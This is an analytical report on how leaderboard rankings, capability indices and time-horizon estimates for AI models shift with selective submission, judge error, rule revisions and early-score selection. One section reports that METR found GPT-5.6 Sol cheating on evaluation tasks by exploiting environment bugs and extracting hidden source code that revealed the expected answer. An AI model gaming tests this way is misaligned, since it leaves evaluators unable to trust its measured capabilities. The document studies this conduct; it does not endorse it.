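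Arena introduced the "preliminary" label in September 2025. In its original reply, Arena had planned to use the label only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule covers every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label.

LMArena was slower to change how it chose models for comparison. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), highly rated models still appeared more often. In its April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described the chances of selection as "typically uniform", though Arena could still favour new and leading models. That version also allowed a developer to choose the system prompt for its public model, but Arena has since removed the sentence allowing this.

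These changes address lucky scores and mismatched versions better than they address unequal access. A developer with 27 versions can still test them all privately, publish only one score and keep the conversation data that Arena shares from those tests. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with developers, and Cohere has one in the ranking. Arena reports that its business reached an annualised $100 million in eight months.

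### When nobody knows how many versions there were

To correct a published lead for selective submission, an auditor would need k, the number of versions the developer tested, and ρ, the correlation between their scores. Developers rarely reveal k, and estimating ρ would require the unpublished results of the versions they discarded. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by k, works for any ρ, but it is too strict when the versions are much alike, and it still requires k.

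Yang and Chen therefore ask instead how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its lead stopped being convincing. They compare this with Rosenthal's "file-drawer number" (1979), the number of unpublished studies finding no effect that it would take to overturn a published result.

They start with the developer's lead over a particular rival and divide it by its standard error to get a standardised lead, z. They then assume the case in which luck can do most, where every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. With scores measured in units of σ, the probability that the best of k versions leads by more than m is the average, over all values of G, of

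1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k

G is the luck that affects all the versions' leads alike, including the rival's own luck, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Raising Φ to the power k gives the probability that every version stays below m, and one minus that is the probability that at least one exceeds m. Yang and Chen count a lead as supported if the average is 5 per cent or less.

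Since the answer depends on ρ, Yang and Chen present it as a *sensitivity curve*, which gives the largest k at which the lead is still supported for each assumed minimum correlation between versions. For example, a lead might still be supported with up to 17 hidden versions if every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. A reader who suspects 27 versions would have to assume a higher correlation to accept the lead. Yang and Chen use the minimum because an average can mislead. If a developer tests 20 near-copies and one very different version, the average correlation is high, but the different version gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

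In the scenarios examined, 27 correlated versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, so a correction that assumes independence would often be too strict.

### How a small test can dominate a composite score

The relevant ρ is the correlation between the scores that decide the ranking. Yang and Chen studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their unweighted mean accuracy on six benchmarks. To show the effect of averaging, they trained five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on two of the six benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems).

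GSM8K supplies only 8.6 per cent of the questions. But a benchmark with fewer questions gives a noisier average, and both averages count equally in the composite score. If individual questions vary equally on both tests, GSM8K's share of the composite's variance is

(1/1,319) / (1/1,319 + 1/14,042) ≈ 0.91

and Yang and Chen found about 91 per cent in their data.

The versions' errors correlated at 0.94 on MMLU and only 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the questions gives MMLU 91.4% of the weight and a correlation of roughly 0.914 × 0.94 + 0.086 × 0.40, or 0.89. Weighting each benchmark by its share of the composite's variance gives roughly 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40, or 0.45. Yang and Chen estimate 0.90 and 0.46, respectively. An auditor who used the pooled correlation would expect 27 versions to inflate the score by about 0.6σ, when the correct figure is 1.5σ.

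A developer that picks the best of many versions on this composite is therefore mostly picking the one that was luckiest on GSM8K. By the same calculation, doubling the number of GSM8K problems would reduce the composite's standard error by about a quarter, whereas using ten times as many MMLU questions would reduce it by only 4 per cent. A leaderboard could also give GSM8K less weight, but then the weight given to mathematics would depend partly on the size of the test.

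The correlation also depends on what the auditor treats as random. The figure of 0.46 applies when asking how the scores might differ with other questions from the same subjects. When Yang and Chen treated the 57 MMLU subjects as a sample too, ρ rose to 0.92, probably because MMLU then contributes much more of the noise and the versions largely agree on it. The formula then gives an inflation of 0.6σ, but σ is larger because the choice of subjects adds uncertainty.

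### Leads that the data do not support

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbouring one from another developer. Even before any correction for selection, 391 of these leads were not significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires a z of about 1.64. The median z was 0.17.

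The leaderboard can still separate models that are far apart. If every gap between adjacent models were the size of the median one and had the same standard error, a model about ten places above another would have a statistically significant lead. But the order of close neighbours contains very little information, so a funder who gives compute to the top five models and none to the sixth is probably relying on noise.

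Yang and Chen looked more closely at five leads near the top of the first and second editions. They assumed 27 hidden versions, the number from Meta's tests on Arena, because nobody has documented how many versions developers tested for this leaderboard.

| Edition and rank | z | No correction | Bonferroni, 27 versions | Yang and Chen's method, 27 versions with ρ of at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
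| First, 1st | 2.61 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| First, 2nd | 3.26 | Supported | Supported | Method does not apply |
| First, 3rd | 1.81 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Second, 1st | 2.44 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Second, 4th | 3.01 | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The method doesn't apply in the second row because that model's results correlate too closely with its rival's, so the row is not evidence against the lead.

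The number of hidden versions matters most for the top model of the first edition. A z of 2.61 or more would occur by chance about 0.45 per cent of the time, so under Bonferroni the lead stays significant at the 5 per cent level with 11 versions (11 × 0.45 is just under 5) but not with 12. For it to stay significant with 27 by Yang and Chen's method, the versions would have to correlate at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after allowing for uncertainty in the method's other inputs. Yang and Chen measured the correlations in 12 public families of related models and in six sets of versions they trained themselves. The highest minimum correlation for any family or set was 0.79, with individual questions treated as the sample. But another company's hidden versions could be more alike than any of these.

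Yang and Chen stress that an unsupported lead isn't evidence that the developer tested anything in secret. Two honest developers with similar models will produce one too. A supported lead doesn't rule out gaming either, because a developer that trained its model on the test questions could have a large and statistically solid lead. The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of versions before it saw any scores. If it used early results to design the next version, the guarantee no longer holds, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

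### Error that standard intervals leave out

All these calculations depend on an accurate standard error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) argues that the standard error is often too small when a language model marks the answers. A different judge or a differently worded prompt would give different marks, but the usual formula counts only the variation between test items.

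The usual 95 per cent confidence interval becomes less reliable as the sample grows, because it leaves out the error from the choice of judge and prompt. Suppose that this choice shifts a model's score by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. With 500 questions, the interval is about 4.4 points either way and includes the true score about 86 per cent of the time. With 5,000 questions, it shrinks to 1.4 points either way, but the error from the judge and prompt stays the same, so the interval includes the true score only about 49 per cent of the time. Messing found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena data, while intervals that included the missing error stayed correct 95 per cent of the time.

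A fixed judge also helps a developer that tests many versions, because one of them may happen to suit that judge's biases. Messing estimates that a better-designed test, which averages over choices such as which judge to use, narrows the potential range of gaming by roughly 43 per cent. In the formula for selective submission, inflation is proportional to σ, so reducing σ by 43 per cent would reduce inflation by 43 per cent for any k and ρ. On MMLU, Messing roughly halved the estimation error without increasing the budget, by dividing the calls more carefully between judges, prompts and questions. However, averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

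## Revision records: the same system under different scoring rules

Evaluators sometimes change a scoring rule and rescore the same model. Any difference between the two results then comes from the rule or from random variation. Evaluators publish many of these revisions, so outsiders don't need access to a company's records to see how much of a score depends on the rule.

### Three time horizons for one model

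METR measures a model's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert and fits a logistic curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one-half. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors stresses that it isn't the time a model can work alone and that many people overstate its precision.

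In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

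| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model attempts 16-hour tasks 20 times, with 8 honest successes, 6 honest failures and 6 runs in which it cheats. Suppose also that its odds of success halve whenever tasks become four times as long. If cheating counts as failure, the odds at 16 hours are 8 to 12 and the horizon is about 7 hours. If the evaluator discards the six cheating runs, the odds are 8 to 6 and the horizon is about 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 14 to 6 and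 the horizon is about 87 hours. The differences are large because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in that rate moves the 50 per cent point a long way.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the two larger figures, and the interval for the smallest extends to 40 hours. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, discarding those runs would also inflate the estimate. The standard rule may make the estimate too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly.

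The choice of scoring rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR instead relied on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. If a rule had required scrutiny above 24 hours, officials would have had to choose which of the three figures to use.

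### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and scores a model partly by how few actions it needs compared with human players. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from it.

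| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the second harness with no reasoning effort than on the first with maximum effort. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

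OpenAI had argued for these settings before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommends these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, use them.

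ARC Prize considers the Standard result the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It accepts that the other harness measures what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. Standard's common interface suits a ranking, but the other harness's higher figure is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know what customers could do with Astra, since any developer can use the same features.

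OpenAI promoted the higher figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft of OpenAI's launch post gave 98.6 per cent, while the live post gave 99.99. In ARC Prize's results, the Provider Adapter score is 98.6 at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best setting. Its post said that scores were the highest achieved at any effort level.

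Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize has since promised to report results from both harnesses with clear labels.

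### Capability indices that change version

A composite score can change even when every test result stays the same, because its operator can replace the tests or change their weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a widely quoted composite score called the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25 per cent.

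Artificial Analysis has to convert some results before averaging them. For example, AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, rates models by comparing their work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25 per cent. It also freezes the rating when it adds a model to the index. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of AI models, points out that the separately published rating can change later, so a reader who recalculates the index from current ratings may get a different total.

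The index has had more than a dozen versions since January 2024. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*. Small updates can also shift scores noticeably. Sol scored 59 at its launch in July, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that mark some of the answers and updated one of the tests, and said these changes raised scores slightly. By early September, Sol's score was 61.

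Astra also scored 61 at launch, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. It also dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it. Version 4.3 followed within a week, with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis then put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1.

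| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The new version changed the ranking as well as the scale. Astra's score fell by less than the others, so it overtook Opus 5 and gained a six-point lead over Sol. Two components account for about four of the six points. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one) was 51 per cent against Sol's 92, which adds 2.05 points at a weight of 5 per cent. Its 19.2-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench adds 1.92 at a weight of 10 per cent. The earlier version also counted hallucination, at 4 per cent, but losses on other tests cancelled the gain. Version 4.3 removed one of those tests, on customer support for a bank.

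The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, works differently. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available results. In its simplest form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 60 per cent on a hard test can therefore receive a higher value than one that scores 90 per cent on an easy test, even if no benchmark includes both. Adding a harder benchmark doesn't automatically lower everyone's value, since the calculation allows for its difficulty.

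New results still change the estimates a little. Epoch AI's value for OpenAI's o1 rose from 142.3 in one edition to 142.7 in a later one. The choice of models also affects trends calculated from the index. Globaia reports that METR obtained a higher trend figure from Anthropic's own version of the index than Anthropic's system card gave, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Corrections to tests and calculations

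METR (2026) revised its time-horizon estimates in January 2026, when it enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the GPT-4 version with the larger fall therefore grew 3.6-fold, although neither model had changed. The extra tasks made the estimates for recent models more precise, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

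Two months later, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following limited data too closely. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon could have dropped to 9.6 hours, below a 10-hour cut-off. Growth would also have looked slower. If horizons had risen from 1 hour to 8 in a year, they would have doubled every four months. Cutting the later figure to 6.4 hours would have lengthened the doubling time to about four and a half months.

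Recent models' horizons are more sensitive to such choices because the best models now complete most of the tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that even the larger suite was nearly saturated. With few failures in the data, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

Tests can also have faults that evaluators discover only after years of use. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs discussed earlier. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those audited, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

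OpenAI had chosen those 138 because models often failed them, so the other 362 probably have fewer faults. Even so, if the 82 faulty tests rejected every correct repair that wasn't written in the expected way, a model that fixed every bug could score as low as 83.6 per cent. A model that had memorised the official repairs could score higher.

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark instead of withdrawing it. The update, which includes *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the benchmark's problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, down from 50. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, while Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version. Faulty problems can't explain most of that rise unless they were far more common in Tier 4 than elsewhere. But a correction of this size could easily reverse the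 order of two models a few points apart.

### A fixed cut-off on a revised index

If a regulator had decided in July 2026 to examine every model with an Intelligence Index of 50 or more, the rule would have covered all three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family at first, but none of them by September.

| Model | Version 4.1, July | Version 4.3, September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 |
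| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 |

On an index with a stable scale, a fixed cut-off covers more models as systems improve, as happens with a fixed compute threshold. GPT-5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025 with 150, and Astra reached 167 a year later, according to Epoch AI. A cut-off at 150 would have covered only the leading model in 2025, but a growing number of ordinary ones afterwards. On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, scores climb between versions and drop when the tests change, so the number of models above a fixed cut-off rises and falls.

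A regulator could select by rank instead. A rule covering the top three models would have missed Astra at launch, when Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all scored higher, but included it within a week. Naming one version of the index in the rule would prevent such jumps. But models would eventually saturate the old tests, and developers would have longer to fit their systems to those tests.

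A regulator could also score several models under both versions and move the cut-off by the average change. The four models in the earlier comparison fell by an average of 11.75 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, so a cut-off of 60 would become about 48. This keeps the difficulty roughly the same, but Sol, which had just passed the old cut-off with 61, would miss the new one with 47. Moving the cut-off cannot preserve every classification when a revision changes the order of the models.

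### Telling a correction from a favour

The size and direction of a revision's effect on scores are weak evidence of the publisher's motive. A revision that helps one company may still be honest. METR's regularisation fix lowered the newest models' scores most because the mistake had affected them most. A publisher can also have a sound technical reason for a change but make it only because its own product benefits.

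OpenAI kept no record of revisions to its launch post for Astra, so an outsider can conclude little about them. Forlini found the following changes by comparing archived copies of the page.

| Figure in the post | First copy | Later on launch day | By the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
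| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Several of these changes made Astra look better against its rivals, at least briefly. The ExploitBench change made it look worse, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test. The FrontierMath percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points may reflect only four problems.

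OpenAI said scores varied by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and described the edits as fixes meant to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies also rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They noted that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Chance could easily produce a gap between 4.2 and 2 per cent in two separate runs of 200 items, but would almost never do so with 2,000.

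Artificial Analysis documented its changes better, giving reasons, weights and a version history. It wrote that it had planned the new tests for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. One adjustment may have hurt Astra, whose score on GDP.pdf fell from 33.2 to 31 per cent after the company changed how it processed page images. But the timing, a day after Astra's release, leaves room for doubt about this account. Old scores are also hard to find. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves the company's original judgement of "similar performance" to Sol, while Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated six days after the launch, gives only the new score of 53.

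Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about an assessment whenever they revise a score. An outsider would also need the old and new figures, the number of items and runs, and every affected model's result under both rules to tell whether the revision corrected an error or favoured particular models. A dated description of the change, published before anyone knew which models' scores would change, would be most useful. METR's treatment of cheating comes close to this standard because it was already the normal rule when METR tested Sol, and METR published the alternatives alongside it.

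The record should also state who could have blocked a result, because archived copies can reveal an edited figure but not one that a company stopped an evaluator from publishing. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

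## Experiments on giving compute to the systems with the best early scores

Developers also use scores internally to decide which unfinished systems to train further. A laboratory may have dozens of candidate data sets, architectures and training settings, too many to train a full-size model with each. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that experiments already cost more than the final training run. The laboratory therefore tests each candidate with a short training run or a small model, and gives most of the compute to those that score best.

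### Successive halving and Hyperband

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes successive halving, a simple way to give more compute to the systems with the best early scores. Suppose a team has 16 candidates and needs 16 units of compute to train each one in full. It trains all 16 for one unit, ranks them by their loss on text or images kept out of training, and drops the worse half. It then doubles the length of training for the rest, and repeats the ranking and halving until one is left.

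| Round | Candidates | Total training of each | Compute added in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 units. Training all 16 candidates in full would take 256, so the team saves 81 per cent. If it has to restart training from the beginning in each round, every round takes 16 units and the saving falls to 69 per cent. In both cases, half the candidates are dropped after a sixteenth of full training.

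Li and colleagues also work out when early scores are certain to rank two candidates correctly. If the final losses will be 2.0 and 2.2, the ranking is certain once each candidate's loss is within 0.1 of its final value, half the difference between the two final losses. Candidates that learn slowly or end up close together therefore need longer runs. A team choosing between candidates can't know in advance how long to run them, because it doesn't know their final losses.

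Hyperband hedges against this by repeating successive halving with different starting lengths. In this example, it would start 16 candidates at 1 unit, then 10 new ones at 2 units, 7 at 4, 5 at 8 and 5 at 16. The last five train in full from the start, so a misleading early score can't eliminate any of them. Hyperband uses about five times as much compute as one series of rounds, but *DEHB* (2021) notes that it is at most a constant factor slower than training randomly chosen candidates in full.

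Early scores worked well in Li and colleagues' own tests, which used networks that are tiny by current standards. On three image-recognition data sets, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times faster than random search. On two of them, repeating only the series with the shortest starting length did even better. On a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate starting length was best.

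### When learning curves cross

Successive halving can discard the best candidate if that candidate scores poorly early in training. Suppose that candidate A has a loss of 2.4 + 0.6/t after t units of training, and candidate B has a loss of 2.0 + 1.6/t. A has the lower loss until t = 2.5, so a cut before then that keeps only one of them will drop B, even though B would reach a lower loss with more training.

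| Units of training | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| 16 | 2.44 | 2.10 |

The curves cross at 2.5 units, and B finishes well ahead. But if A and seven other candidates have a loss below 3.6 after one unit, B ranks ninth and the team drops it in the first round. The team can't detect the mistake from its records, because they contain no later score for B.

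The team could start all 16 candidates at 4 units, by which time B has overtaken A, but that would take 128 units of compute instead of 48. Hyperband's later series would also rank B above A, but each series draws new candidates, which might not include B.

### Short-horizon bias

An early score can also systematically favour one kind of candidate. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes a model's parameters. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that choosing learning rates by near-term loss tends to produce rates that are too low.

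Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so the parameters keep jumping around the values that would fit best. When a team lowers the learning rate, the jumps shrink and the loss drops almost immediately, even though the model has learned little more. But the model then learns more slowly. This does the most harm in directions where the loss changes gently, because the parameters still have a long way to go in them.

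Wu and colleagues' mathematical model can be used to quantify this trade-off. Suppose the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, and the team cuts a high learning rate to a tenth of its value. With a suitable starting rate, the cut removes about 95 per cent of the loss due to jumps in the steep direction within 30 steps. But after 250 steps, training has covered only 22 per cent of the distance to the minimum in the gentle direction, compared with 92 per cent at the original rate.

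In their own test, with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, a schedule planned for the whole run kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, then lowered it, and reached a final loss of 4.25. A rule that minimised the loss at each next step ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from a well-chosen constant rate. They found the same pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. By 20,000 steps, the schedule that gave the lowest loss after 100 steps had a training loss over a thousand times higher than that of a schedule chosen for the full length. The gap in recognition errors was smaller.

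A candidate whose learning rate falls early therefore has an advantage in the first round of successive halving. The team can reduce this advantage by briefly lowering the learning rate in every run before measuring the loss. When Wu and colleagues added 50 steps with a falling learning rate to each trial run in their mathematical model, the scores favoured higher learning rates.

### Small models as a guide to large ones

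A team can also save compute by shrinking the model. Developers often choose training data this way, but they usually train a large model only on the data they chose, so they can't tell whether the rejected data would have been better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. When they compared collections in pairs, results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which collection was better for a billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time. None of the eight methods they tried for extrapolating from several small sizes was more accurate for the same compute.

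The reliability of the ranking depends on the test. Small models can score so badly on a test that the differences between their scores are mostly luck, a problem that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes. On two programming tests, Magnusson and colleagues got almost no useful information from the share of problems solved. When they instead measured the probability that the small models assigned to a correct answer, they ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly.

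Other researchers report rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures of web text. The correlation was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, a size that an earlier method had recommended. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that mixtures of two sources ranked almost the same at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of small and large models remained highly correlated across different training data, even when the small models used 370 times less compute.

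Ranking is harder when one ranking has to serve several purposes. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), models with 70 million parameters ranked data mixtures well by their loss on one type of text. They were much less accurate when the ranking had to account for three average losses at once, so the researchers used models four times as large.

These correlations may also be higher than they would be in commercial practice, where one team picks the data and another then tunes the large model's settings to suit it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) imitated this process with 23 data sets. The correlation between the small models' rankings and the tuned larger model's was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates, but above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. In one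 comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of a data set and a version of it with more of the duplicate text removed.

This is consistent with the work on short-horizon bias. A very low learning rate can give a fair comparison of data sets if every candidate gets the same rate, even though it is a poor way to train a model.

### Where rankings reverse

The best option for some design choices depends on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a scarce text collection during training and found that the harm from repetition grows faster with model size than the benefit. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) reports that, in models converted from an ordinary language model, the better-performing architecture also changes with size.

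| Choice | Better at the smaller size | Better at the larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over mathematical text | 16 rather than 8, at 50 million parameters | 8 rather than 16, at 80 and 520 million |
| Passes over Wikipedia-based text | 36 rather than 24, at 35 million | 24 rather than 36, at 80 million |
| Architecture | xLSTM, at 140 and 360 million | Gated DeltaNet, at 1.7 billion |

For mathematical text, a team that relied on the 50-million-parameter result would have chosen 16 passes instead of 8. At 520 million parameters, 16 passes took twice as much training as 8 and gave a higher loss in all 12 paired runs, by about 0.5 on average.

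Keeping more than one candidate helps only if the team chooses them well. Wang and Kanamori tested seven repetition counts at 520 million parameters on medical papers and court decisions. For both collections, the count that did best at that size was outside the top three at 80 million. When they chose three by extrapolating the trend from 35 to 80 million parameters, the shortlist included the best count both times. Training the small models and only the shortlisted large ones would have used about 66 per cent less compute than training all seven large models. In the earlier example, this method would mean considering how quickly B was catching up as well as its current loss.

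When teams compare architectures, the result also depends on how well they have tuned each one. Lourie and colleagues found that only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. They could see no regular relationship between size and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could predict the loss of larger models accurately.

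They then tested their approach on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle: whether to place a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, before or after its other main components. Placing them before, which is now standard, worked better in their small models. But the extrapolation to larger models was ambiguous. The rejected design eventually came out ahead if each design was allowed to approach a different minimum loss, but not if both were assumed to have the same minimum. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new design would be.

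Small tests can also hide an improvement. Rotary position embedding, a way of representing word order that works well in large language models, brought no gain in the very small models tested in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025).

### Built-in distortion and deliberate tuning

In all these experiments, the early score was misleading even though no one was trying to win compute. Wu and colleagues' learning rates fell too soon because a program was minimising the near-term loss, as it was designed to. This is one way Goodhart's law can apply when no one is gaming the metric.

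A team that wants more compute could use the same effects on purpose:

- It could lower its learning rate shortly before a review. The early score would improve, but the final model might be worse.
- It could try 256 combinations of settings for its own architecture and 4 for a rival's. Both scores would be genuine, but the comparison would mostly measure effort.
- It could run the same candidate several times and report the best result, as with selective submission on leaderboards. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeated runs of a billion-parameter model could differ by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

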